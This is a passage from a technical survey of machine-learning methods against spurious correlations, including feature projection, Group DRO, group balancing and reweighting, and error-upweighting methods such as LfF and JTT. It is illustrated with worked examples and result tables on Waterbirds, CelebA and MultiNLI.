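Projection can fail when both features are linear. Suppose x₁ and x₂ both equal the label, so the only training inputs are (1, 1) and (−1, −1). A linear classifier trained from zero weights will weight both coordinates equally, because every gradient points along (1, 1). Projecting out that direction sends both inputs to (0, 0). This removes the core feature as well as the spurious one, so the second model's inputs contain no information about the label.

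In experiments on real images, Morwani and colleagues trained networks with 100 hidden units on the 2,048 features from a frozen ResNet50. On Waterbirds, the network depended almost entirely on three directions. Replacing an image's values in all the other directions with those of another image lowered accuracy only from 91.9% to 91.5%, while replacing its values in just those three lowered it to 62.5%.

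Deleting such directions made the second model only somewhat different from the first. Two Waterbirds models trained independently shared 97% of their mistakes, as a percentage of the mistakes made by whichever model made fewer. With OrthoP, they shared 85%. The ResNet features probably contain many copies of the same information, so removing three directions leaves other copies behind. The combined models withstood random noise in the ResNet features better than an ordinary pair did, but that doesn't show they would cope better with a changed correlation.

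### Blocking directions in every layer

Yunis applies projection inside the network and repeats it over many rounds. The method uses the singular value decomposition, which writes a layer's weight matrix as a sum of pieces σuvᵀ. A piece of strength σ responds to one pattern v in the layer's input by producing an output pattern u. Yunis treats the strongest pieces as the features the network has learned.

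The first round is ordinary training. Afterwards, Yunis stores the input patterns of the three strongest pieces in each layer except the last, gives the network new random weights and trains it again on the same data. Every gradient ∇W now passes through a projection before the update:

∇W ← ∇W (I − VVᵀ)

The columns of V are the stored patterns and I is the identity matrix. Yunis projects the weights in the same way, so that layer of the new network cannot respond to a stored pattern. Each further round stores three more patterns per layer.

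Yunis tested the method on MNIST-CIFAR with a four-layer fully connected network and up to 50 rounds. To find out which half of the image a network used, Yunis replaced the digit with one from the other class, kept the label and measured the error, then did the same with the vehicle. In the early rounds, replacing the digit produced errors close to 100% and replacing the vehicle had no effect. In the late rounds, replacing the vehicle produced errors above 60%, so most predictions now followed the vehicle. The first layer's strongest patterns began as plain digit detectors, turned into detectors of ever finer curves, and responded much to the vehicle only once little of the digit was left to use.

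Two controls help explain the result. In the first, Yunis flattened the gradients and the stored singular directions into long vectors before the projection, and the network did not learn the vehicles. A vector with many thousands of entries can be made orthogonal to a few others without changing in any way that matters, whereas the matrix version rules out specific input patterns. The second control trained linear classifiers to recognize the vehicle from the middle layers of five networks. Accuracy was 65.1% for networks from early rounds and 69.3% for those from late rounds, with a standard deviation of 3.9 points for the latter. This gain is small compared with the change in the exchange tests, so the late networks may mostly be using vehicle information that the early ones also contained.

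The procedure can run without knowledge of the spurious feature, but choosing which round to use requires it. Training error stayed near zero throughout, while error on ordinary validation images rose over the rounds. Choosing the round with the best validation accuracy would therefore select the digit classifier. The width of the hidden layer also limits the number of rounds. In a layer with 256 units, 50 rounds of three patterns each use 150 of the 256 available directions.

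The method had little effect on a larger network. Yunis trained ten ResNet18s on ten ImageNet classes, combined their features and fitted a linear classifier to recognize the 100 classes of CIFAR-100. Accuracy was 30.4% with the projection and 29.8% with ordinary random restarts, and the networks' representations were about as similar in both cases. Yunis suspects that the projected networks learned the same features again in a different arrangement, such as a reordering of the coordinates, which later layers can easily undo. Training with a loss that directly penalizes similar representations gave an accuracy of 35.7%.

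### Limiting outputs, masking inputs and collecting features

Spectral decoupling, which *Gradient Starvation* (2020) introduced, removes nothing. It keeps the network from becoming so confident on the basis of one feature that too little loss remains to drive the learning of others. For labels yᵢ of +1 or −1 and raw outputs (logits) ŷᵢ, the method minimizes

Σᵢ log(1 + exp(−yᵢŷᵢ)) + (λ/2) Σᵢ ŷᵢ²

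The first sum is the ordinary classification loss, and the second penalizes large logits. With λ = 0.1, the total loss for one example is lowest when the logit favors the correct class by about 1.6, which gives that class a probability of 84%. Training therefore pushes the logit for every example toward a moderate value.

In the paper's illustration, two classes of points form interlocking crescents with a narrow gap between them. An ordinary network separates the classes using almost only the horizontal coordinate, and its boundary passes very close to the points. A network trained with the penalty learns a curved boundary that uses both coordinates and stays farther from the points.

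The formula also suggests that the method will not help when the simple feature has the same value in every example of a class. That feature can then give every example the ideal logit by itself, so learning a second feature would not reduce the loss. Horizontal position, by contrast, gives some points large logits and others small ones, which a second feature can even out. MNIST digits come close to the uniform case, which is consistent with the chance-level results that Teney and colleagues obtained with spectral decoupling on the harder blocks of their collages.

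*MaskTune* (2022) masks the parts of each image that a trained model relies on, then fine-tunes the model on the masked images with their original labels, so that the model has to predict the same label from other parts of the image. This suits a spurious feature with a definite location, such as a mark on an X-ray. The paper notes that masking may fail when a camera or scanner shifts every pixel value slightly. The spurious feature then covers the whole image, so a mask large enough to hide it would hide everything else too.

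Zhang, Lopez-Paz and Bottou (2022), in *Rich Feature Construction for the Optimization-Generalization Dilemma*, train models in several rounds and keep the features from every round. Later rounds concentrate on examples that earlier models got wrong. The combined features are richer than those from a single round. But fewer examples remain after each round, and Yunis objects that a small set can easily contain its own spurious correlations. If the simple feature is completely correlated with the label, the first model may get every example right and leave none for later rounds.

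### Whether the first feature learned is the spurious one

Most of these methods make sense only if the network learns the spurious feature first. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) proves that this happens in a simplified model of training when the spurious feature is both frequent in the data and stronger than the core feature. Those conditions are plausible for Waterbirds, where the background fills most of the picture, but they may not hold for other datasets.

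In *Complexity Matters*, Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024) tested the assumption with artificial features whose difficulty they could set. The inputs are strings of +1s and −1s. A core feature, computed from some of the positions, determines the label. A simpler spurious feature, computed from other positions, agrees with the label in, say, 90% of examples.

What happened depended on the kind of feature. One kind was a parity, the product of all the relevant positions, which gives no partial credit: a network that has worked out only some of the positions does no better than chance. The other was a staircase, which is +1 when the sum

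x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ + …

is at least zero, and −1 otherwise. A network can learn this sum one term at a time, and the early terms are easy even when the complete feature is hard. When both features were staircases, one with 7 terms and the other with 14, the network learned them concurrently. Erasing what such a network knows early in training would erase the first steps of the core feature too.

Qiu and colleagues argue that natural features resemble staircase functions more than parity functions, because their learning curves look like those of staircases and they also build on simpler features. If they are right, networks usually don't begin with a phase in which they learn only spurious features. They report that methods that depend on such a phase can fail completely.

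Their experiments also suggest that a spurious feature does not permanently prevent a network from learning the core one. The spurious feature slowed learning of the core feature, even when it was nearly as complex as the core feature. But with an unlimited supply of new examples, the network eventually learned the core feature perfectly at a correlation of 99%. The spurious feature stayed in the network, mostly in separate hidden units. Training for longer can therefore do part of what suppression is meant to do when data is plentiful and includes counterexamples, but not when the correlation is complete.

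### Choosing an optimizer by the strength of the spurious feature

The optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into weight updates, also affects which features a network learns first. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath, 2026) compares stochastic gradient descent (SGD) with Adam, long the usual choice for deep networks, and with Muon, a newer optimizer that DeepSeek used for its V4 model.

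SGD changes the weights in proportion to the gradient, so if a layer's gradient has singular values of 10 and 1, the weights move ten times as far in the first direction as in the second. Muon sets all nonzero singular values of the update to approximately 1, so the weights move about equally far in both. In the linear networks that Dragutinović and colleagues analyze, SGD therefore learns features one after another, strongest first, while a simplified Muon learns them all at the same speed.

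Earlier work had concluded that this makes Muon and Adam safer than SGD when a spurious feature is present. To check, Dragutinović and colleagues added one bright pixel to each MNIST training image, at a position that depended on the digit, so that both the digit and the pixel predicted the label. They trained a small convolutional network on these images and tested it on digits with no added pixel and digits with the pixel in the position for a different class.

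At the standard brightness, SGD did better than both Muon and Adam. It learned the core feature, the digit, first and relied on it alone for longer. When digit and pixel conflicted, SGD's final network followed the digit more often than the pixel, while Muon's did the reverse. SGD's network still followed the digit more often when training was extended from 10 epochs to 100.

As the pixel became brighter, SGD's advantage shrank and then became a disadvantage, because the pixel had become the dominant feature and SGD concentrated on it. Muon, which learned both features together, did better. The same reversal occurred when only 90% or 95% of the training images had the pixel. In those cases, a bright pixel also reduced Adam's performance less than SGD's.

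Networks trained with SGD relied more on the handwritten digit than on the single pixel as long as the pixel was faint, even though a single pixel is about as simple as a feature can be. By Shah and colleagues' measure, one linear cut is enough to detect it. The order in which features are learned evidently depends on how strongly they show up in the input as well as on how complicated they are.

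Most of the comparisons use each network's peak accuracy on test images where the correlation did not hold, so they assume someone can stop training at that peak. The experiments were also small, each taking minutes on one graphics card, and Dragutinović and colleagues leave open what happens at larger scale.

Learning everything at once had another drawback in an experiment with a small transformer, which learned to continue sequences that step around a cycle of eight numbers. The training sequences used steps of 1, 2, 3, −1 and −3. When trained with SGD, the model handled the unseen step of −2 nearly as well as the familiar step of 2. It did poorly on −2 when trained with Muon, apparently because it had learned each step separately instead of finding the rule they share.

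Muon also does not solve the hardest case. When Yunis used it to train a network on MNIST-CIFAR, the network still did not use the vehicles. The digit and the bright pixel are both easy to detect, so learning them at equal speeds can lead a network to use both. Recognizing a vehicle takes several layers of computation, and early in training the gradient may have no direction that corresponds to it.

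## Training for the worst-off group with group labels

Group labels remove the need to assume that whatever a network learns first is spurious. If the training set contains some counterexamples to the spurious correlation and annotators have recorded each example's group, training can give the minority groups more influence by minimizing the loss on the group where the model does worst or by balancing the groups in the data.

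### The Group DRO objective

Group distributionally robust optimization (Group DRO) replaces ERM's average over all examples with the largest average loss in any group. If L_g(θ) is the average training loss in group g for a network with parameters θ, training aims for

min over θ of [ max over g of L_g(θ) ]

Suppose a partly trained network has the following losses on Waterbirds. The last column belongs to the training algorithm.

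| Group | Share of training set | Loss | Group weight after one step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 73.0% | 0.1 | 0.14 |
| Landbird on water | 3.8% | 0.9 | 0.30 |
| Waterbird on land | 1.2% | 1.2 | 0.41 |
| Waterbird on water | 22.0% | 0.2 | 0.15 |

The ERM loss is 0.17, and the Group DRO loss is 1.2. Halving the loss on landbirds on land would lower the ERM loss about five times as much as halving the loss on waterbirds on land. Only the second change would lower the Group DRO loss.

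The average loss on any new mixture of the same four groups cannot exceed the largest group loss. A network with a low Group DRO loss should therefore perform well however the groups' proportions change, provided its losses on new examples are similar to those in training.

Jumping to the worst group at every step makes training unstable, so Sagawa and colleagues shift the emphasis gradually. Their algorithm keeps a weight q_g for each group and updates it with a step size η:

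q_g ← q_g · exp(η L_g), then divide all the weights by their sum

In the table, the weights start at 0.25 each and η is 1. The exponentials of the four losses are 1.11, 2.46, 3.32 and 1.22, and dividing each by their sum, 8.11, gives the new weights. The network then takes a gradient step on the weighted loss Σ q_g L_g. If the losses never changed, the weight of waterbirds on land would reach 0.95 after ten updates. In practice, that group's loss falls as the network trains, and another group may then have the highest loss.

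The procedure takes less than 5% longer than ordinary training. Sagawa and colleagues prove that it converges when the loss is convex, but the loss of a deep network is not convex.

### Why the objective needs strong regularization

An overparameterized network has enough parameters to fit every training example. Once its loss on every example is close to zero, so are the average loss, which ERM minimizes, and the worst group's loss, which Group DRO minimizes. Both objectives are then nearly minimized, whether the network has learned to recognize waterbirds on land or merely memorized the 56 training images of them.

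Sagawa and colleagues tried two ways of preventing a perfect fit. The first was a stronger L2 penalty, which adds λ times the sum of the squared parameters to the loss. They raised λ from the usual 0.0001 to 1.0 on Waterbirds and 0.1 on CelebA. The second was early stopping, which for the image networks meant a single pass through the training data. The table gives test accuracy in percent.

| Dataset and regularization | ERM, average | ERM, worst group | Group DRO, average | Group DRO, worst group |
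|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, standard | 97.3 | 60.0 | 97.4 | 76.9 |
| Waterbirds, strong L2 | 95.7 | 21.3 | 96.6 | 84.6 |
| Waterbirds, early stopping | 93.8 | 6.7 | 93.2 | 86.0 |
| CelebA, standard | 94.8 | 41.1 | 94.7 | 41.1 |
| CelebA, strong L2 | 95.8 | 37.8 | 93.5 | 86.7 |
| CelebA, early stopping | 94.6 | 25.0 | 91.8 | 88.3 |
| MultiNLI, standard | 82.5 | 65.7 | 82.0 | 66.4 |
| MultiNLI, early stopping | 82.8 | 66.0 | 81.4 | 77.7 |

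Regularization by itself made ERM worse on the two image datasets. A network that can't fit every training example makes some errors, and errors in the smallest groups add the least to the average loss that ERM minimizes. With the strong penalty on Waterbirds, ERM's worst-group accuracy on the training images was 35.7%, while Group DRO's was 97.5%. The penalty also limits memorization, so more of Group DRO's training accuracy carries over to new images. Under the same regularization, Group DRO's average accuracy was at most 2.8 points below ERM's.

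Sagawa and colleagues conclude that Group DRO does no better than ERM without strong regularization. Their results on CelebA and MultiNLI fit this conclusion, but on Waterbirds they report a gain of 17 points. Training on two objectives with the same minimum value can still produce different networks, which may explain the gain. The right kind of regularization also depends on the network. A stronger L2 penalty did not help BERT, the language model they trained on MultiNLI, but early stopping did.

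Even with the strong penalty, the smallest Waterbirds group lost 15.4 points of accuracy between training and test, compared with 1.0 point for the largest. Sagawa and colleagues therefore add C/√n_g to each group's loss before taking the maximum, where n_g is the number of training examples in the group and C is a constant. With C = 2, the value that worked best on Waterbirds, this adds 0.27 for the group of 56 and 0.03 for the group of 3,498, so training has to reduce the small group's loss further. Worst-group accuracy rose from 84.6% to 90.5% on Waterbirds, while average accuracy fell by 2.9 points. On CelebA, worst-group accuracy rose from 86.7% to 87.8%. At C = 4, the correction was too large and the model did worse on the large groups.

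### Balancing the groups instead

A simpler method uses the same labels to balance the groups and then trains as usual. Subsampling discards examples at random until every group is as small as the smallest. Reweighting keeps all the examples but counts those in small groups more heavily, or draws them more often.

On Waterbirds, subsampling leaves 56 images per group, for a total of 224 of the 4,795 training images (4.7%). The background matches the label in half of these, down from 95% in the full training set, so the background alone no longer helps predict the label. On CelebA, subsampling leaves 5,548 of 162,770 images.

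Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021) compared these options with Group DRO in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*. They tried 50 random hyperparameter settings for each method and dataset, ran each setting five times, and selected by worst-group accuracy on validation data with group labels. The table gives worst-group test accuracy in percent.

| Method | CelebA | Waterbirds | MultiNLI | CivilComments | Mean |
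|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 79.7 | 85.5 | 67.6 | 61.3 | 73.5 |
| Reweighting classes only | 82.9 | 86.1 | 68.0 | 67.5 | 76.2 |
| Reweighting groups | 84.3 | 87.6 | 69.6 | 72.0 | 78.4 |
| Subsampling groups | 85.6 | 89.1 | 68.9 | 71.8 | 78.8 |
| Group DRO | 86.9 | 87.1 | 78.0 | 69.9 | 80.5 |

Subsampling trails Group DRO by 1.7 points on average, entirely because of MultiNLI. On the other three datasets together, subsampling is slightly ahead, but the differences there among methods that use group labels are not statistically significant. Subsampling was also faster, taking 5 minutes per pass through the data compared with 39 for Group DRO.

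Idrissi and colleagues suggest that MultiNLI is different because its spurious feature is mild. By their counts, only about 7% of the training pairs contain one of the negation words, so a network has to learn other features anyway. Balancing the six groups by subsampling leaves 9,126 of 206,175 pairs, which discards most of the data to remove a weak correlation. Group DRO sets its weights from the losses, so it can shift them only as far as needed. In Sagawa and colleagues' comparison, reweighting did worse than ERM on MultiNLI (64.8% against 66.4%), apparently because it overemphasized the rarest group.

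Reweighting and Group DRO also differ in theory. If the loss is convex, some fixed set of weights gives the same solution as Group DRO, although finding those weights is as hard as solving the original problem. If the loss is not convex, such weights may not exist. Sagawa and colleagues construct an example with two data points in which Group DRO reaches a worst loss of 0.6, while any fixed weights give a worst loss of 1.0.

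ERM does far better on Waterbirds and CelebA in Idrissi and colleagues' experiments than in Sagawa and colleagues' experiments with standard regularization. Choosing hyperparameters by worst-group validation accuracy can't explain the whole difference, because ERM still reached only 63.7% and 47.8% when Sagawa and colleagues chose the penalty and stopping time that way. Idrissi and colleagues also searched more widely, including over learning rates and batch sizes. Gains over an untuned ERM baseline therefore overstate what Group DRO adds.

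In these experiments, group labels also mattered more for choosing a model than for training one. When Idrissi and colleagues selected models by average validation accuracy instead, Group DRO's mean fell by 14.9 points to 65.6%, below the 73.5% that ERM reached with group labels used only for selection.

### Why reweighting fades

When Idrissi and colleagues allowed only weak regularization and no early stopping, reweighting and Group DRO each lost more than 10 points on average, while subsampling lost 1.5.

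Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, had found that the effect of weighting can fade during training. They trained a network to tell cats from dogs and counted one class up to 256 times as heavily as the other. Early in training, the share of test images that the network called dogs followed these weights, but after 1,000 passes through the data, it showed no clear relation to them. *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025) repeated these experiments and also found that the effect fades.

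Reweighting examples has less effect as a network's scores grow. For a correctly classified example with a large score s in favor of the right class, the usual loss is about exp(−s). To balance Waterbirds, each waterbird on land must count about 62 times as much as a landbird on land. Multiplying exp(−s) by 62 has the same effect as lowering s by log 62, or about 4.1. This is a large change when s is 5, but a network that classifies every training example correctly can keep reducing its loss by scaling up all its scores, and the same change is very small when s is 500.

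For a linear classifier, gradient descent then approaches the boundary farthest from the nearest training points. This boundary depends only on where the points are, so counting a point 62 times doesn't move it. Deleting points can move it, which explains why subsampling keeps its effect. An L2 penalty helps reweighting because it stops the scores from growing. Byrd and Lipton found that dropout, which doesn't penalize large parameters, didn't restore the effect of reweighting.

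In *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021) explain this process formally. *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM* (2022) extends the argument to methods whose weights change during training, such as Group DRO. Without regularization, these methods eventually perform no better than ERM.

In *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) trained networks of increasing width on CelebA with reweighted groups. The narrowest network had a worst-group test error of 25.6%. Networks wide enough to fit all the training data had a lower average error, but their worst-group error rose above 60%.

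Their explanation is that large models tend to learn solutions that require memorizing few examples. Suppose the easily learned part of a bird's shape gives the right label for 90% of the Waterbirds images. A network that relies on shape has to memorize about 480 exceptions, while one that relies on the background has to memorize only 240. In the subsampled set of 224 images, shape leaves about 22 exceptions and the background leaves 112, so relying on shape now requires less memorization.

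Simulations support this account. When 90% of the examples were in the majority groups and the spurious feature was much less noisy than the core one, large models had a worst-group error of about 55%, compared with 28.5% for the best small model. When the groups were equal in size, or the spurious feature carried no signal, large models did better than small ones. *Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?* (2022) proves a related result for maximum-margin classifiers on data with heavy tails, where extreme values are fairly common.

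### Losses that widen the margin for small groups

Weights fade because their effect stays constant while the scores grow. A factor that multiplies the score itself grows along with it. Kini, Oymak and colleagues (2021), in *Label-Imbalanced and Group-Sensitive Classification under Overparameterization*, use this in their vector-scaling loss. For a label y of +1 or −1 and a raw output f(x), the loss of an example in group g is

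ω_g · log( 1 + exp( −Δ_g · y f(x) + ι_g ) )

The constant ω_g is an ordinary weight, ι_g is an additive adjustment, and Δ_g is the multiplier, which is smaller for small groups. In Kini and colleagues' Waterbirds experiment, Δ_g was 1 for landbirds on land and 0.29 for waterbirds on land. Late in training, a waterbird on land therefore needs a score about 3.5 times as large as a landbird on land does to reach the same loss. For a linear classifier, this moves the final boundary away from the minority examples, however long training lasts.

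The multiplier has the opposite effect at the start of training. When all scores are near zero, Δ_g acts like an ordinary weight, so a small value reduces the influence of the minority examples. A larger ι_g for small groups compensates for this, and its effect fades later, when it is no longer needed.

Behnia, Wang and Thrampoulidis (2022), in *On how to avoid exacerbating spurious correlations when models are overparameterized*, study a linear classifier on synthetic data with many more dimensions than examples, in which the core feature is at least as strong as the spurious one. They prove that with suitable multipliers, the worst-group error can approach zero as the dimension grows, no matter how rare the minority is. They also prove that with only weights and additive terms, the error can stay above a fixed value when the minority is very rare and the two features are about equally strong.

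Kini and colleagues also trained a ResNet50 on Waterbirds for 300 epochs without stopping early. The table gives worst-group accuracy in percent.

| Adjustment to the loss | Without Group DRO | With Group DRO |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.1 | 75.2 |
| Additive term only | 70.1 | 74.3 |
| Multiplier only | 75.4 | 79.9 |
| Both | 76.7 | 78.9 |

The multiplier accounts for most of the improvement, as the theory predicts. But every figure is well below the 89.1% that Idrissi and colleagues got from subsampling and the 90.5% that Sagawa and colleagues got from Group DRO with a strong penalty and size adjustments. The comparison is somewhat unfair to Kini and colleagues, who did not tune the multipliers. Still, these losses seem most useful for training that continues after the model fits the training data perfectly, and there is little reason to do that on Waterbirds.

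### Group-robust objectives since 2025

Later work still needs regularization. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) uses Group DRO to repair networks that already rely on a spurious feature, instead of training new ones. It again applies an unusually strong L2 penalty to keep the network from overfitting the minority examples. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) analyzes theoretically how such a penalty, the structure of the data and overparameterization together determine how much a regression model relies on spurious features.

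*Distributionally Robust BEST-RQ For Speech Representation Learning* (2026) adds a penalty to the objective, equal to λ times the KL divergence between the group weights and equal weights. For fixed losses, the best weights are proportional to exp(L_g/λ). With λ = 1 and the Waterbirds losses from the first table, this gives 0.14, 0.30, 0.41 and 0.15, the same as one step of Sagawa and colleagues' algorithm. Repeated steps of that algorithm would keep shifting weight to the worst group, whereas here the weights stay at these values. As λ approaches zero, the method becomes ordinary Group DRO, and as λ grows, it approaches a plain average over groups.

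Researchers have also applied the objective to language models, using other kinds of groups. *RobustDebias* (2026) groups sentences by the people they mention, with gendered language in one group and religious terms in another. *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (2026) sorts prompts by difficulty and concentrates training on the bin with the highest loss. This keeps easy prompts from dominating training, but the bins do not record spurious features, so a shortcut that worked equally well on easy and hard prompts would not raise any bin's loss.

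*Adaptive Sampling and Clipping for Private Worst-Case Group Optimization* (2026) combines training for the worst-off group with differential privacy, which limits how much any single training example can influence the model. The two are likely to conflict, because good accuracy in a small group depends on a few examples having a large influence.

### Where group labels fall short

Group DRO and group balancing both need counterexamples. *Distributionally Robust Optimization over Incomparable Spaces* (2026) requires every group to be nonempty in its definition of the problem. An empty group has no loss to minimize, and balancing to its size would discard the whole dataset. On Lee and colleagues' Waterbirds-CC, the two remaining groups are the same as the two classes, so Group DRO could at most balance the classes, and it scored slightly below chance.

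Wrong group labels are most harmful in small groups. Suppose annotators record 5% of the 1,057 waterbirds on water as being on land. These 53 images would join the 56 waterbirds that are actually on land and make up nearly half the group. A network that relied on the background would classify all 53 correctly, so the group's average loss would be much lower than the loss on the other 56. If many class labels in a group are wrong instead, the group's loss stays high even for a good network, and Group DRO keeps giving it weight.

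Approximate group labels can still help. Sagawa and colleagues repeated their CelebA experiment with groups defined by lipstick instead of gender, along with four irrelevant attributes such as eyeglasses. Worst-group accuracy over the original four groups was 78.9%, compared with 86.7% when they used the correct attribute and 37.8% for ERM with the same strong penalty.

Neither approach protects against a spurious feature that nobody has labeled. If most waterbird photographs carried the same watermark, whether the background was land or water, a network could use it to do well on average in all four groups. Labeling the watermark too would double the number of groups. The CelebA experiment with five attributes already had 64 groups. When there are several shortcuts, some groups may contain few or no examples.

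Every training example also needs a group label. This requirement is the main reason researchers developed methods that infer the groups from a first model's mistakes, or that retrain only one layer on a small balanced set.

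## Upweighting the examples a first model gets wrong

A network that classifies birds by their background misclassifies most waterbirds on land and landbirds on water. Its training errors can therefore stand in for group labels, and a second network can train with more weight on the misclassified examples. Nobody has to label the training images by group, but the errors are informative only if the first network relies on the spurious feature.

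Garg, Aïvodji and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification*, express this as a formula. Suppose the spurious feature agrees with the label in a share ρ of the training examples, and the first model departs from that feature in a share ε of its predictions, equally often in every group. The minority groups' share of its errors is then

(1 − ε)(1 − ρ) / [ ερ + (1 − ε)(1 − ρ) ]

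On Waterbirds, the label matches the background in 95% of images (ρ = 0.95), and the other 5% make up the minority groups. If the first model's predictions differ from the background on 2% of the images in each group (ε = 0.02), 72% of its errors come from the minority groups. That share falls to 50% with ε = 0.05 and 17% with ε = 0.2. Minority images make up most of the errors only if the model's predictions match the background more often than the labels do.

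### Learning from Failure: two networks at once

In *Learning from Failure*, Nam, Cha and colleagues (2020) first tested when a spurious correlation does harm. In their version of Colored-MNIST, each digit has its own color in 99% of the training images. A network trained to recognize the digit reached 50.3% accuracy on test images with unrelated colors, compared with 96.4% for one trained without the correlation. When they trained a network to recognize the color instead, with the digit as the spurious feature, the correlation barely lowered accuracy (99.97%, compared with 100% without it).

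The correlation was harmful only when the spurious feature was easier to learn. In that case, the loss on the counterexamples rose at first and began to fall only once the loss on the other images was close to zero. In the harmless case, the two losses were almost the same, so a first model's errors would be of little help in telling the groups apart.

Their method, LfF, trains two networks on the same batches. The first is meant to rely on the easy feature even more than an ordinary network does. If p is the probability it assigns to the correct class, it minimizes

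(1 − pᑫ) / q

instead of the usual loss, −log p. The constant q lies between 0 and 1. The gradient of this loss is the usual gradient multiplied by pᑫ. With q = 0.5, an image with p = 0.9 keeps 95% of its usual influence on the weights, while an image with p = 0.1 keeps only 32%. Images that fit the easy feature soon have a high p, so they dominate the rest of the training.

The second network uses the usual loss but weights each example by

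W = ℓ_B / (ℓ_B + ℓ_D)

where ℓ_B is the first network's usual loss on that example and ℓ_D is the second network's. Suppose that early in training the second network gives the correct class a probability of 0.5 on every image, for a loss of 0.69. If the first network gives a waterbird on water a probability of 0.95, its loss is 0.05 and W is 0.07. If it gives a waterbird on land a probability of 0.1, its loss is 2.30 and W is 0.77. The waterbird on land then counts about eleven times as much.

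The table gives average accuracy, in percent, on test images without the correlation. In Corrupted CIFAR-10, each class of object usually appears with its own kind of image corruption.

| Dataset | Training images that fit the correlation | ERM | LfF | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored-MNIST | 95% | 77.6 | 85.4 | 84.5 |
| Colored-MNIST | 99.5% | 35.3 | 63.4 | 59.7 |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10 | 95% | 45.2 | 60.0 | 53.2 |
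| Corrupted CIFAR-10 | 99.5% | 17.9 | 31.7 | 29.3 |

LfF has higher average accuracy than Group DRO here without using any color or corruption labels in training, but Group DRO does not optimize average accuracy. On the CelebA images that break the correlation between hair color and gender, Group DRO was slightly more accurate than LfF (83.4% against 81.2%), while ERM reached 52.5%.

The method depends on the first network's unusual loss. When Nam and colleagues replaced it with the standard one, accuracy on Colored-MNIST with a 99% correlation fell from 74.0% to 49.9%, about the same as ERM. An ordinary network gets roughly half of the counterexamples right by the end of training, so its errors are much less useful for identifying them.

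### Just Train Twice

Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*, showed that an ordinary first network can work if its training stops early enough. Their method, JTT, has three steps:

1. Train a network by ERM for T passes through the data.
2. Collect the training examples it misclassifies, called the error set.
3. Train a new network by ERM on a dataset that contains each example in the error set λ times and every other example once.

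The first model's training must stop early because a model trained for longer can fit every training example, leaving no errors to upweight. The ResNet50 that Sagawa and colleagues trained by ERM eventually classified every Waterbirds training image correctly.

Suppose the first network misclassifies 170 of the 4,795 Waterbirds training images, and 150 of these are among the 240 minority images. With λ = 50, each misclassified image counts 50 times and every other image counts once. The minority groups then have a total weight of 150 × 50 + 90 = 7,590, and the majority groups have 20 × 50 + 4,535 = 5,535. This raises the minority share from 5% to about 58%, so in the weighted data the background is associated with the wrong class more often than with the right one.

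JTT's actual error set on Waterbirds was less clear-cut. Liu and colleagues report how common each group was in it, which is enough to estimate the counts. The last column uses λ = 100, the value they selected.

| Training group | Images | In the error set | Share of weight before | Share of weight after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 49 | 1.2% | 16% |
| Landbird on water | 184 | 69 | 3.8% | 23% |
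| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 136 | 22.0% | 48% |
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 4 | 73.0% | 13% |

More than half of the errors are waterbirds on water, whose background suggests the correct label. Liu and colleagues suspect that the first network gets them wrong because waterbirds are the rarer class. After upweighting, waterbirds make up, by weight, 56% of the images with land backgrounds and 67% of those with water backgrounds, so the background does little to predict the label. When Liu and colleagues removed the waterbirds on water from the error set, worst-group accuracy fell from 86.7% to 80.7%.

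Replacing each image in JTT's error set with a random image from the same group changed worst-group accuracy by only 0.7 points. JTT therefore seems to work by changing the proportions of the groups rather than by finding especially instructive images.

### Results against ERM and Group DRO

The table compares worst-group accuracy in percent. Every method's hyperparameters were tuned on validation data with group labels, but only Group DRO used group labels in training. CVaR DRO minimizes the average loss on a fixed fraction of the training examples, those with the highest current loss.

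| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 72.6 | 47.2 | 67.9 | 57.4 |
| CVaR DRO | 75.9 | 64.4 | 68.0 | 60.5 |
| LfF | 78.0 | 77.2 | 70.2 | 58.8 |
| JTT | 86.7 | 81.1 | 72.6 | 69.3 |
| Group DRO | 91.4 | 88.9 | 77.7 | 69.9 |

Liu and colleagues calculate that JTT closes 75% of the gap between ERM and Group DRO on average. Its average accuracy is 4.2 points below the best method's.

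JTT's gain on images, like Group DRO's, depends heavily on the ERM baseline. In Idrissi and colleagues' wider hyperparameter search, ERM came within two points of these JTT results on both Waterbirds and CelebA. The CivilComments result has a simpler explanation, which is that JTT mostly upweighted toxic comments, the rarer class. Toxic comments were about 8.5 times as common in the error set as in the training data, whichever identity they mentioned, while non-toxic ones were less than a tenth as common. Liu and colleagues note that balancing the labels does about as well on this dataset as Group DRO.

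CVaR DRO also emphasizes difficult examples but gained much less, apparently because its selection keeps changing. Once the network learns the selected images, their loss falls and others replace them. On Waterbirds, waterbirds on land made up 19% of JTT's error set but only 1% to 10% of the images that CVaR DRO emphasized at any one time. When Liu and colleagues recomputed JTT's error set every 10 passes, worst-group accuracy dropped to 77.1%.

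### Mislabeled examples

If the first model relies on the background, its predictions also differ from the labels of mislabeled majority images. Suppose another 200 majority images in the worked example are mislabeled, such as a landbird on land labeled "waterbird". The first network predicts "landbird", which counts as an error, so JTT repeats the image 50 times with its wrong label.

The error set now contains 370 images. The minority groups still have a weight of 7,590, but the majority images have a weight of 220 × 50 + 4,335 = 15,335, so the minority share falls from 58% to 33%. The wrong labels do more harm than the drop in minority share. Mislabeled images made up 4% of the original training set and now have 44% of the total weight. Among the images whose bird matches the background, about 65% of the weight is on the wrong class. A network can fit this dataset only by memorizing the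 mislabeled images or by learning to get ordinary ones wrong.

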